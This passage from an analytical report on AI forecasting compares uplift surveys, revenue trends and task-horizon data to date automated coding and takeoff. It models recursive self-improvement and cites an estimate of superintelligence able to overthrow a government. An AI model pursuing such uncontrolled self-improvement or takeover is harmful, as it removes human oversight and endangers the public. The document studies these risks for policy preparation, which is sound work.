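| AC requires 32x | 5.0 | September 2028 |
| Present uplift is 1.2x | 6.6 | Spring 2029 |
| Present uplift is 1.04x | 8.9 | Spring 2030 |

The projected date of AC depends more on the doubling time than on the starting value. Each extra month in the doubling time delays AC by more than four months, whereas halving the estimate of the present gain adds only one doubling.

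Both inputs come partly from surveys. The 4x is the average answer Anthropic's staff gave in April. The two lowest values are the ends of the range in a METR study, and METR thought both were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04x as roughly a lower bound.

Kokotajlo's estimate of the doubling time starts from two Anthropic surveys. Staff put their uplift at 1.25x with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 and at 4x with Mythos Preview seven months later. The gain above 1x rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, and so doubled about every two months. Mythos Preview was ahead of Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthens the doubling time to 3.5 months. Kokotajlo then moved to 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Ryan Greenblatt, who both sensed that the true figure was longer.

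Staff probably exaggerate their gains, but the AI Futures Project replies that a bias affects the doubling time only if it has been growing. If people always report twice their true gain, the reported and true gains double equally fast. A bigger worry is that the trend has only two points, and they come from different kinds of survey. The 1.25x is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the 4x is a geometric mean from a later poll. If a comparable figure for the first survey were 1.5x, the corrected doubling time would be nearly 5 months instead of 3.5.

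The method can go badly wrong with a poor input, such as the October poll in which Anthropic's staff claimed a gain of about 12x. If the gain starts at 12x and doubles every 5 months, it reaches the AC level in four months, in February 2027. But METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence because people had put little effort into them, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

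#### A survey at OpenAI

A survey at OpenAI comes closer to the trade-off that defines AC. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, reports that the median respondent among research staff said they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep their best coding agents for three months. If output is proportional to headcount, the remaining 60% with AI would do as much as the whole team without it, which implies an uplift of 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7x.

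This is also Greenblatt's private estimate for AI research labour as a whole, which Kokotajlo used as one of his sources. Uplift for coding alone should be higher, so 2x looks reasonable. The answers are still opinions, and the true uplift would be lower if a team could choose whom to lose, because it would give up its least productive members first.

#### From faster engineers to no engineers

A reader of the August forecast asked why a large speed-up should mean that a company can dismiss its programmers. If AI does 95% of coding work instantly and people do the remaining 5% at their old speed, the team is 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's level for AC. But if AI cannot do that last 5% at all, the company would produce nothing without its programmers, so AC has not arrived.

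The full model deals with this by assuming that the share of coding tasks AI can do follows an S-shaped curve with an upper limit above 100%, so AI eventually learns them all. The group considers it unrealistic that some important coding tasks would stay out of reach forever. That seems right, but AI could take years to learn the remaining tasks after uplift reaches 20x. Evidence of AI finishing whole projects without engineers would bear on AC more directly than any speed-up.

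Halstead raises the related possibility that AI's judgement and alignment (whether it reliably does what its users intend) will improve more slowly than its technical skill. The uplift trend would then slow once engineers spent most of their time checking work that AI had finished long before.

### Revenue

The revenue method extends the trend in the leading AI developer's annualised revenue. So far, revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, which has been rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters expect revenue growth to slow soon and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year. They tie revenue to capability instead of time so that the forecast will change if data-centre construction slows or AI speeds up research.

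Nobody knows what revenue a company would have when it automates its own coding, and *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* concedes that it is also unclear what revenue would count as AGI. In December 2025, the group discussed a simple revenue extrapolation as an alternative to its own model. It started from about $20 billion a year for a leading company, with growth of 4.1 times a year, and reached $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031. A threshold of $1 trillion would have given autumn 2028. Even with sixfold annual growth, a tenfold error in the threshold moves the date by 15 months.

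Revenue also depends on how much computing power a company sets aside for customers and how much profit it makes on each use. A company could raise revenue without improving its models, or build an AC and keep it for internal research. Marcus compares such forecasts to predicting from a baby's early growth that it will weigh a trillion pounds. One advantage of this method over the surveys is that revenue is harder to exaggerate than a survey answer.

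### Real tasks at OpenAI and Google

Naam objects that the benchmark trend describes neither how well AI does real research work nor how fast it is improving at it. His essay, also published as *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses records of how AI did on tasks that staff at two AI companies gave it. In September, OpenAI published monthly success rates for January to July in its first *Research acceleration* post (2026). Google then published similar data for a single period, and OpenAI extended its series to October.

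Naam estimates from these data that the 80% horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He raised the OpenAI figure to allow for impossible or ambiguous requests and for faults in the tools the AI used. Among the models METR tested, the 80% horizon doubled with every 5 ECI points. This rule predicts horizons of about six hours at Google and nine hours at OpenAI, which are 41 and 33 times as long as Naam's estimates. The curve in the original *AI 2027* is too high by a factor of more than 100.

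METR and the *AI 2027* team expected some gap. METR measures tasks by how long a generally skilled programmer takes, and a specialist who knows the code may be up to ten times faster. OpenAI's researchers are specialists, so a task that METR would count as ten hours might take them one hour. That could reduce the 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam thinks the rest comes from how messy real work is.

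A constant 33-fold gap would only delay the forecast by about 20 months, which is five doublings at four months each. But Naam finds that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts. If he is right, adding 20 months to the benchmark date is not enough.

OpenAI's published success rates give a more mixed picture. From March to October, unaided success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting METR's S-shaped curve to these figures gives rough horizons. The 50% horizon rises from about 50 minutes in March to about 2 hours 15 minutes in October, doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark pace. The 80% horizon barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. The 80% figures are less reliable because they describe tasks much shorter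 than those in the data, but they agree with Naam's finding. OpenAI's agents seem to be improving quickly at long tasks while still failing too many short ones.

One reason may be that many failures have little to do with a task's length. In October, OpenAI's agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for running finished models. If agents fail at some kinds of work however long the task is, the 80% horizon will stay short until they improve at that work. An Automated Coder would have to be good at writing code for running models, so the 25% success rate is a serious reason to doubt that AC is close.

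The company data have weaknesses that a fixed benchmark avoids. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. If researchers now delegate work they would not have trusted to AI in March, the success rates understate the improvement. Naam's growth claim also covers only four months.

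Forecasters had answered parts of this objection before Naam made it. Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, accepts that METR's tasks are tidier than real work, but points out that AI did worse on the tasks METR rated as messier while improving on them at a similar rate. This would mean that AI reaches the same level on messy tasks, only later. None of those tasks was as messy as new research, however, so the finding may not carry over to work at OpenAI. The AI Futures Project had also shifted most of the weight in its forecast to uplift, which does not require benchmark tasks to resemble real ones.

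Naam's evidence shows that a benchmark horizon of one week does not mean an AI can do a week of an engineer's work. The evidence on growth is only suggestive, because the result depends so much on the success rate. The effect on the date of AC could be large. If the 80% horizon on real tasks starts at 16 minutes in October 2026 and doubles every four months, it reaches one working year in early 2031. If it doubles every eight months, it gets there in 2035. Requiring a year may be too strict, because real tasks are harder than METR's. Requiring one working month would give late 2029 at the faster rate.

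### How much the agreement between methods proves

In August, the three methods gave similar dates for AC, which surprised the group. Kokotajlo was struck that they had done so "independently", since he had guessed the inputs without working out what dates they would produce. He took the agreement as some reason for more confidence. A fourth comparison, with the pace of events in *AI 2027*, also gave similar dates. He judged that events were moving at about 75% of that speed, which would put AC in mid-2027, or early 2028 if the true figure was 60%.

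The raw data do come from different sources, so an error in METR's tasks would not affect Anthropic's surveys, and an error in either would not affect a company's accounts. If extending the uplift trend had given a date of 2028 and extending the revenue trend had given 2045, the forecasters would have learned that at least one of their assumptions was badly wrong.

But all three methods depend on how fast the ECI rises. If it rises 15 points a year and the 80% horizon doubles every 5 points, the horizon doubles every four months, which matches Kokotajlo's figure. The same 15 points correspond to a tenfold rise in revenue. If the index rose half as fast as it does now, all three methods would give later dates, because uplift in the full model also depends on capability. Recent estimates of the rate are close together. iXBT gives 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on OpenAI's internal version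 of the index, and Epoch AI estimates 14 since late 2024.

The same three people also guessed the levels. Someone who already expects AC around 2028 may find a horizon of one year or an uplift of 20x plausible partly because it fits that expectation, even without doing the calculation. The three acknowledge that they may have had this bias. They tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, but Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before he set his own uplift figures.

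Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement between three separate teams. It shows that Kokotajlo's guesses are consistent with each other and that his date does not depend on one method. Forecasters who expect later dates could test this by choosing the three levels themselves before anyone calculates the results. Measured uplift will be another test, because Kokotajlo's simple curve requires about 3x in January 2027 and 5x in June. Halstead responded by widening his forecast. The model put the chance of AC at 70% by January 2030 and almost 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident, so he lowered the figures to 60% and 80%.

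## From automated coding to takeoff

An Automated Coder would speed up AI research, but progress would keep accelerating only if each improvement in AI added enough research labour to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding the next one.

Automating AI research could give OpenAI the equivalent of 20 million researchers, according to a rough estimate in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. Leading AI companies employ thousands. The estimate is based on OpenAI having enough chips to generate about ten trillion tokens (fragments of words) a day, and on an AI agent using about 500,000 tokens for a task that takes a human researcher one working day. It assumes that expert-level AI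 will cost no more to run than today's models, and it counts all of OpenAI's capacity for running models, including what now serves customers.

### The growth equation

Most models of takeoff adapt an equation that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe technological progress in general:

dS/dt = c · S^(1−b) · R^a

Here S is the quality of AI software, meaning how much useful AI work a company gets from a fixed stock of chips. R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much progress speeds up when research effort increases. If a is 0.7, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.6 times as fast, because they duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If b is 1 and the research staff stays the same size, the growth rate of S halves every time S doubles.

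Now suppose that AI does all the research. Doubling S lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Replacing R with S, and letting c absorb the constant of proportionality, gives dS/dt = c · S^(1−b+a). Dividing by S gives the growth rate:

(dS/dt) / S = c · S^(a−b)

This growth rate increases with S only if a is greater than b, that is, if r = a/b is greater than 1. If r is exactly 1, S grows exponentially, and if r is below 1, growth slows. The table shows what happens over ten doublings of S, a roughly thousandfold improvement, when b is 1. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes 4.5 months, Chan and colleagues' figure for how long software improvements now take to double training efficiency.

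| a (equal to r when b = 1) | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings, compared with the first | Time if the first takes 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 5.8 times as long | About 2 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 times as long | Nearly 4 years |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | About 20 times as long | About 7½ years |

With an r of 0.8, AI software would still become a thousand times better without any new chips, but society would have much longer to adjust.

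The ratio r determines whether progress accelerates, and the difference a − b determines how sharply. Chan and colleagues use a = 1.40 and b = 1.01, which are averages from a study by Epoch AI. With these values, each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

An a of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the rate of progress. Growth models usually assume a is at most 1. Halving both exponents leaves r unchanged but increases the time to a tenfold speed-up from 17 months to about 32, so the time depends on the size of the exponents as well as on whether r exceeds 1.

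### Estimates of r

Forecasters can estimate r from history, including years when people did nearly all the research. If S and R both grow at steady rates, b times the growth rate of S must equal a times the growth rate of R, so r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) estimates these rates at 0.92 and 0.86 a year on a logarithmic scale, meaning that each year AI gets about 2.5 times as much done per unit of computation and research staff at leading companies grow about 2.4-fold. Dividing the two rates gives an r of 1.07.

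Tadepalli compares this result with four earlier studies. Two come from the research organisation Forethought, where Tom Davidson works. He wrote one with Daniel Eth and the other with Thomas Houlden. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill wrote the third for Epoch AI, and Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Ho wrote the fourth.

| Study | Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson (2025) | Several | None given | 1 to 4 |
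| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Erdil and colleagues (2024) | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill (2025) | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The ranges also leave out some likely errors. AI companies' computing power grew very quickly during the years these studies cover, and some software improvements only help at large scale. The studies may therefore attribute to software gains that depended on having more chips, in which case r would be lower in a takeoff that relied on software alone. Other errors could make the estimates too low. For example, most of them omit progress in the training that follows a model's initial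 training. Ho and Whitfill measure research effort by counting the people who publish in a field, which could bias the result either way.

Even the rate of software progress is disputed. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. If research inputs triple each year, as they assume, software progress of 2.5-fold a year implies an r of about 0.8, and tenfold implies 2.1. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computation they used to train recent models, which they have mostly stopped doing.

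### Computing power for experiments

The growth equation treats research as if it needed only researchers. In fact AI companies use most of their research chips for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that experiments took up about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 and final training runs only 10%. How much a shortage of chips would hold back AI researchers depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the two are useful only in fixed proportions, like lorries and drivers. If σ is 1, extra labour always helps, though by less each time. Greenblatt's formula, with its exponents of 0.55 and 0.45, is a case of this kind. For values in between, a standard formula for research output is

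R = [½ · L^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ · E^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where L is labour and E is computing power for experiments. Both equal 1 today, and the halves mean that they matter equally at the start. The table shows how much faster research becomes if labour grows and computing power doesn't.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8x | 2.0x | 2x |
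| 0.8 | 2.7x | 8.3x | 16x |
| 1 | 3.2x | 32x | No limit |

When σ is below 1, the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows, leaving only the computing term, so output approaches a ceiling of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

With ten times the labour, the three rows are so close together that the estimates of Anthropic's speed-up are too noisy to tell them apart. With a thousand times the labour, the top and bottom rows differ by a factor of 16. We therefore can't learn much about how large the speed-up could become by measuring it today.

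Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from changes in the relative prices of labour and computing power, but their estimates range from the two being needed in fixed proportions to one easily replacing the other. Chan and colleagues conclude from this work that a takeoff driven by software alone is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Better algorithms would not remove this limit, because they reduce the computing power needed for experiments and training runs by the same factor, and companies would use the computing power saved to train bigger models.

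Nobody has shown whether experiments have to grow that way. Some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, but researchers can already predict certain large-scale results from very small experiments, and automated researchers might predict them better. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to learn more: companies could ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with both.

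### Tasks that AI cannot do

Research can also slow down because people still have to do part of it. If AI did 90% of research tasks instantly, research could go at most ten times as fast.

That assumes every task is needed in fixed proportion. Tadepalli gives a more general ceiling of (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)), where α is the share of tasks that AI can do and σ now measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. At Tadepalli's central estimate of σ = 0.61, the ceiling is about 6 times the human-only rate when AI can do half the tasks and about 370 times when it can do 90%. Takeoff therefore doesn't require AI to do every task, as long as the share left to humans keeps shrinking fast enough.

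It also requires AI to run on less compute. If AI spreads to new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more work and total research soon stops rising. If AI becomes more efficient without spreading, people become the bottleneck. Tadepalli shows that rapid progress in one cannot make up for slow progress in the other, and estimates a separate r for each: 1.07 for efficiency, which is the figure in the table of estimates, and 3.45 for the spread to new tasks, with a range from 0.60 to 8.22.

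The second number comes from METR's time horizons. Tadepalli assumes that AI can do every research task shorter than its horizon and none longer. Then each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the remaining human work. Naam's data from OpenAI and Google raise doubts about how well benchmark horizons describe real research. But even if horizons on real tasks were growing half as fast, the estimate would be about 1.7, still above 1.

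Both values exceeded 1 in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. The paper stresses that this share is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs only span the published evidence. The model leaves out the computing power that companies need for experiments and training, which makes its results more favourable to takeoff.

### Retraining

An improvement to training helps only once a company has trained a model with it, and large training runs can take three months or more. The growth equation leaves out this delay and treats improvement as continuous, with the odd result that S becomes infinite on a definite date whenever r is above 1. With an a of 1.2, a b of 1 and a first doubling of 4.5 months, S would become infinite after about three years.

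*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) shows that this result disappears if AI improves in steps, with each step being one trip around the feedback loop. If the time a step takes, which Ord calls the generation time, cannot fall below some minimum, only a limited number of steps fit into any period, and each adds a limited amount of capability. Capability can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero, which Ord considers highly unlikely.

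Growth could still be explosive. In one of Ord's examples, each generation adds the square of current capability. If a generation takes three months and capability starts at 1, it rises to 2, 6, 42 and, after a year, 1,806. Real systems are unlikely to improve that way for long, but the example shows that a three-month training run does not by itself make takeoff slow. Companies can also shorten the loop by giving an existing model further training or better tools instead of training a new one from scratch.

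The AI Futures Project ignored retraining time until August 2026, when it began simulating the training runs of the leading company's model. This made its forecast takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead suspected that the forecasting model was still missing other sequential steps, so he imposed a minimum takeoff time of six months on a quarter of his simulations.

### Research taste in the AI Futures Model

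In the AI Futures Model, the step from Automated Coder to Superhuman AI Researcher depends mainly on research taste. Taste matters more than coding by then because computing power limits the number of experiments, and better taste gets more out of each one. Lifland's median guess in August was that an experiment chosen by one of the best researchers is worth about four times as much as one chosen by a typical researcher.

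This stage will be short if AI already has good taste when it automates coding, or if its taste improves quickly. Work by P-Zero Research, which tests AI's taste, led Lifland to raise his estimate of the rate of improvement by about a tenth. Halstead cited preliminary results in which Claude Opus 5 matched human experts. But those tests use tasks with verifiable answers, so AI may do worse on the open-ended choices that researchers face.

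In *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, takeoff after AI has automated all the research depends largely on whether improvements in research taste can sustain the acceleration without better coding or more chips. With Lifland's inputs from December 2025, each doubling of research speed took 20% longer than the one before in the median result, so better taste alone could not sustain it. Doublings became shorter in 38% of simulations.

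Takeoff can be quick even without this effect, since the model also includes growth in computing power. With the same inputs, it gave a 26% chance that the step from Automated Coder to superintelligence would take less than a year and a 43% chance that it would take less than three years. Lifland's own estimates were higher, at 30% and 60%, because he thought AI would speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out, and that companies with abundant AI labour would turn to research that needs fewer experiments.

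These forecasts deserve less confidence than the dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he trusted the model less on takeoff than on timelines and expected little evidence about takeoff in the following year. Forecasters can check a predicted uplift within months, but they have never observed a Superhuman AI Researcher to check takeoff forecasts against.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

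Cunningham and colleagues ask whether AI progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and chips stopped growing. They call such acceleration self-sustaining. It could begin before AI has automated all research, and full automation would not guarantee it.

Their test follows the feedback loop through one doubling of training efficiency. From Epoch AI's data, they estimate that this doubling adds about 4.5 points to a model's ECI score. They take r to be about 1, which means each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort for the next to come as quickly, and more than double it for progress to accelerate. That is roughly 15% more research effort per ECI point. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

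The actual gain seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers little measurable uplift. Even if uplift had since reached the 4x that Anthropic's staff reported in April 2026, the gain would be only 9% per point. At that rate, doubling the efficiency of training raises research effort by about 48% instead of 100%. The true gain is probably lower, since staff tend to overstate their uplift and labour is only part of research effort.

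Cunningham and colleagues think that the gain per point is rising, so their average may already be out of date. The same calculation with Anthropic's October poll suggests how quickly that could happen. Reported uplift tripled from 4x to 12x in about six months. If the company's models followed the general trend and gained 7 or 8 points in that time, the gain was about 16% per point, close to the threshold. But the poll is weak evidence, and Anthropic's models were probably gaining points faster than the general trend, which would lower the figure. The calculation shows that the margin in the September paper is not safe, but it doesn't show that the loop has become self-sustaining.

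Crossing the threshold might also produce only a short burst of progress. If AI improves only some parts of training, the other parts become the bottleneck. And some improvements have a low ceiling. For example, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed.

Progress might also stay narrow. AI could keep improving at software and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, while its other abilities lag because they need data from the physical world or human judgement, which are slow to collect. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term. A Superhuman AI Researcher might then arrive years before an AI that matches top experts at almost everything, although the AI researcher could also discover methods that help the other abilities catch up.

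Chan and colleagues use the same calculation for the present and conclude that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably approaching it. They also conclude that the existing evidence is consistent with a takeoff driven by software. They expect AI to do most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. They think this could cause a takeoff mainly because the Epoch AI estimates of r are above 1.

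There is less evidence on what could slow a takeoff. Chan and colleagues call it mixed for computing power and indirect for tasks that are hard to automate, and they find no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. Their paper is also only partly independent of earlier work, since Davidson and Eth are among its authors and it takes its values of r from existing work. It makes a good case that governments should prepare for a takeoff, which a later section discusses, but it doesn't show that one is likely.

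### How much warning a takeoff would give

The speed of takeoff determines how long governments would have between a visible warning and the later milestones. By Chan and colleagues' figures, the pace of progress would double after about nine and a half months and reach ten times its starting level after 17. A government that noticed the doubling immediately would have less than eight months before the tenfold speed-up, or about 14 months if both exponents were halved. Rules that take two years to put in place would be too late in either case. If r were below 1, progress would slow down and there would be no such deadline.

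This calculation counts the months from when AI does all the research, so Anthropic's doubled pace in October does not mean the count has begun, since people were still directing the work. Measurement would also take up some of the warning time, as METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic suggest.

Earlier warnings leave more time to regulate. In a 2023 report published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, Davidson estimated how long AI would take to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive tasks to all of them. He guessed that this would take 10,000 times as much effective compute, and his model's median was three years. If the median is right, a government that acted within a year of the 20% mark could have rules with a two-year lead time in force by the time AI can do all cognitive tasks. But the three years begin when AI could readily do 20% of tasks, so officials who waited to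 see the effect in employment statistics would have less time.

Early dates and fast takeoffs may also go together. In 17% of the December simulations, research taste drove acceleration at least as strongly as in the *AI 2027* model's central case. Among simulations that reached a superhuman coder in 2027, the share was 35%. If this pattern holds, governments would get the least warning when automation comes early and they have had little time to prepare. Kokotajlo was not sure that the pattern is right. He argued that if automation takes longer, companies will have far more chips by the time it arrives, and takeoff could be extremely fast. In that case, governments should not expect more warning just because an Automated Coder arrives later.

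## How forecasts change when new measurements arrive

Forecasts of takeoff can move by years within a few months. The largest recent change came on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its findings about Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues announced that every author of the AI Futures Project's new update expected a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slowed development much. Lifland's median had been about 2030, according to a post that Mowshowitz quotes. In August, Kokotajlo had put the chance of SAR before 2029 at 50%. METR's report influenced the update's authors most, though they considered other evidence too.

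### From a measurement to a date

METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues estimate from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. One way to get this figure is to assume that speed-ups from different causes multiply. AI's 80% share then applies to the exponent, so AI contributes a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2^0.2, or 1.15. Taking 80% of the extra speed, as an earlier section did, gives a similar figure of 1.8.

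The estimated speed-up due to AI depends more on the inputs than on the method. METR would not be surprised by an overall pace of 1.3x or 3x, which would mean a speed-up due to AI of 1.2x or 2.4x if AI's share were 80%. If AI's share were only 50%, a doubled pace would mean a speed-up due to AI of 1.4x.

Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the August version of the group's model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by as much as 1.7x in November. The 1.7x figure is also five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario, though in August Kokotajlo judged that events were moving at only about 75% of the scenario's speed.

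The group turned the new measurement into a date by filtering its simulations. The AI Futures Model simulates many possible futures, each with different guesses about unknown quantities. Suppose there are 10,000 of them, and that in 400, AI has sped up progress by a factor of 1.7 by November 2026. The forecaster discards the other 9,600 and looks at when SAR arrives in the 400 that match. In the group's exercise, the median arrival date in the matching futures was February 2027.

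That is only three months after the update. SAR comes so soon in these futures partly because the AI in them already has good research taste. In the median case, by September 2026 it was as good as a typical human researcher at choosing experiments. The simulations also allow for further acceleration as AI takes over more of the work.

The group then added a second condition, that AI was speeding up progress by 1.2x in May 2026. This moved the SAR date later, because most of the futures that reached 1.7x in November had been accelerating more steeply than a rise from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months, and the second condition removed many of those steeper futures.

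The authors compared these results with several simpler forecasts.

| Method | What it assumes or extends | Date of SAR |
|---|---|---|
| Filtered AI Futures Model | AI speed-up of 1.7x in November 2026 | February 2027 |
| Research taste | The recent pace of progress continues without accelerating further | July or September 2027 |
| Uplift per ECI point | Each extra point on the index raises research productivity by a growing factor | July or December 2027 |
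| Automation levels | Anthropic's data on how far AI has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Tom Davidson's toy model | Software improvements alone can sustain a takeoff | Sometime in 2027 |
| Labour uplift | Staff's estimates of their own uplift keep growing exponentially | Mid-2028 |

Two of the methods each give two of the dates shown. The research taste method's date depends on whether the calculation allows for uncertainty about its inputs. The uplift per ECI point method gives December if staff report their own uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year earlier and all the speed-up has come since.

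The agreement among these methods is weaker evidence than it seems. Several depend on data from inside Anthropic, so an error in that data could move more than one date. Davidson's model also assumes that software can sustain a takeoff, which is one of the main points in dispute. The research taste method is a useful comparison because it puts SAR in 2027 even if the recent pace continues without further acceleration.

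The authors' final forecasts, which also draw on judgement, put the chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) will arrive before 2028 at 35% to 65%. Even the lowest forecast means about a one-in-three chance that both SAR and TED-AI will arrive within 14 months.

### Weak points in the inference

Filtering on 1.7x treats an uncertain estimate as exact. A more careful method would keep all the simulated futures and weight each one by how likely METR would have been to report what it did in that future. As an invented example, suppose that 20% of the August simulations had a speed-up of about 1.3x and only 4% had about 1.7x, and that METR would have been half as likely to reach its estimate if the true speed-up were 1.3x as if it were 1.7x. The futures at 1.3x would then have a combined weight of 10 and those at 1.7x a combined weight of 4, so 1.3x would still be more likely. Filtering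 on 1.7x would discard these slower futures even though the evidence had not ruled them out.

However, the August probabilities were partly guesses, so such a surprise was good reason to trust the measurement more and the model less. The filtered forecast comes from the same model, so it also deserves less trust. If something outside the model caused the acceleration, the filter would wrongly attribute it to unusually capable AI and base its forecast on that mistake.

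We can check the filtered futures against what AI can do now. If AI already had the research taste of a typical researcher in September, it should be able to make good open-ended research choices. In the results described earlier, Claude Opus 5 did well on tests of taste with verifiable answers, but models did badly when METR asked them to design evaluations. The February date therefore depends heavily on an assumption that the evidence only partly supports.

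Outsiders can't easily check METR's 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning behind it. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement) describes part of the remaining argument. A burst of hiring, a new source of data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted. This argument makes AI a plausible main cause, but it doesn't show that AI's share is 80% rather than, say, 50%.

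The evidence coming from a single company matters less, because only one developer needs to reach SAR. Anthropic's pace could therefore bring SAR forward even if others were slower. But if Anthropic was partly catching up with competitors, its recent pace may not continue now that it is near the front. OpenAI's data also look different. According to Mother Jones, OpenAI reported on 18 November that its rate of progress had increased only slightly on a measure similar to METR's main one.

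Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they considered the subject urgent. They acknowledged that their modelling might contain errors, but thought it very unlikely that any would overturn the main conclusions. To find out why the August model had been wrong, they tested different inputs and changes to its structure. One leading explanation concerns coding ability just short of an Automated Coder. But they called the analysis highly preliminary and reached no strong conclusion, so they changed their dates without yet knowing why the model had been wrong.

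### Support for earlier dates

Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher who neither worked on the Anthropic project nor saw the unredacted report, was among the first to draw a similar conclusion. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) argues that if the acceleration compounds, what she calls a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. In *Crunch time is now more than ever*, Häggström (2026) quotes her calling METR's report the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. But Mother Jones reports that she also wants far more and better evidence.

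Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and sits on OpenAI's board, puts the chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year at one in three if nobody slows development. He gave this estimate as a private citizen in a podcast interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026). It is hard to compare with the AI Futures Project's estimate because it concerns a more extreme outcome. An AI could be better than people at research without being able to overthrow a government. In lectures published as *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he expects much faster gains within the next year or two as AI automates AI research the way it has already automated mathematics.

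Mother Jones calls the idea that AI could overthrow a government by May 2027 an outlier, and reports that even most people who worry about such risks think they are more likely to be a few years away. It also notes that this community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two forecasters who had never discussed the question.

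Mowshowitz thinks the AI Futures Project moved in the right direction but too far. He puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below, and would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. He worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility. He also thinks many people were correcting an old mistake, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. If he is right, part of the November revision came from the forecasters having given company statements little weight. They had some reason to be cautious, since companies can benefit from such claims and outsiders could not check them.

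### Named sceptics

*I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026) makes the most detailed case against the update. Tadepalli had first written an explainer that largely confirmed METR's findings, but became less comfortable with that position over the next two weeks.

METR's report is about AI speeding up AI research. It contains no evidence on whether an AI that excels at that research would soon match top experts in other fields, where progress may depend on data that is slow to collect. Someone who expected a long gap between SAR and TED-AI therefore has no reason to shorten it because of the report. This objection weakens the forecast for TED-AI much more than the one for SAR.

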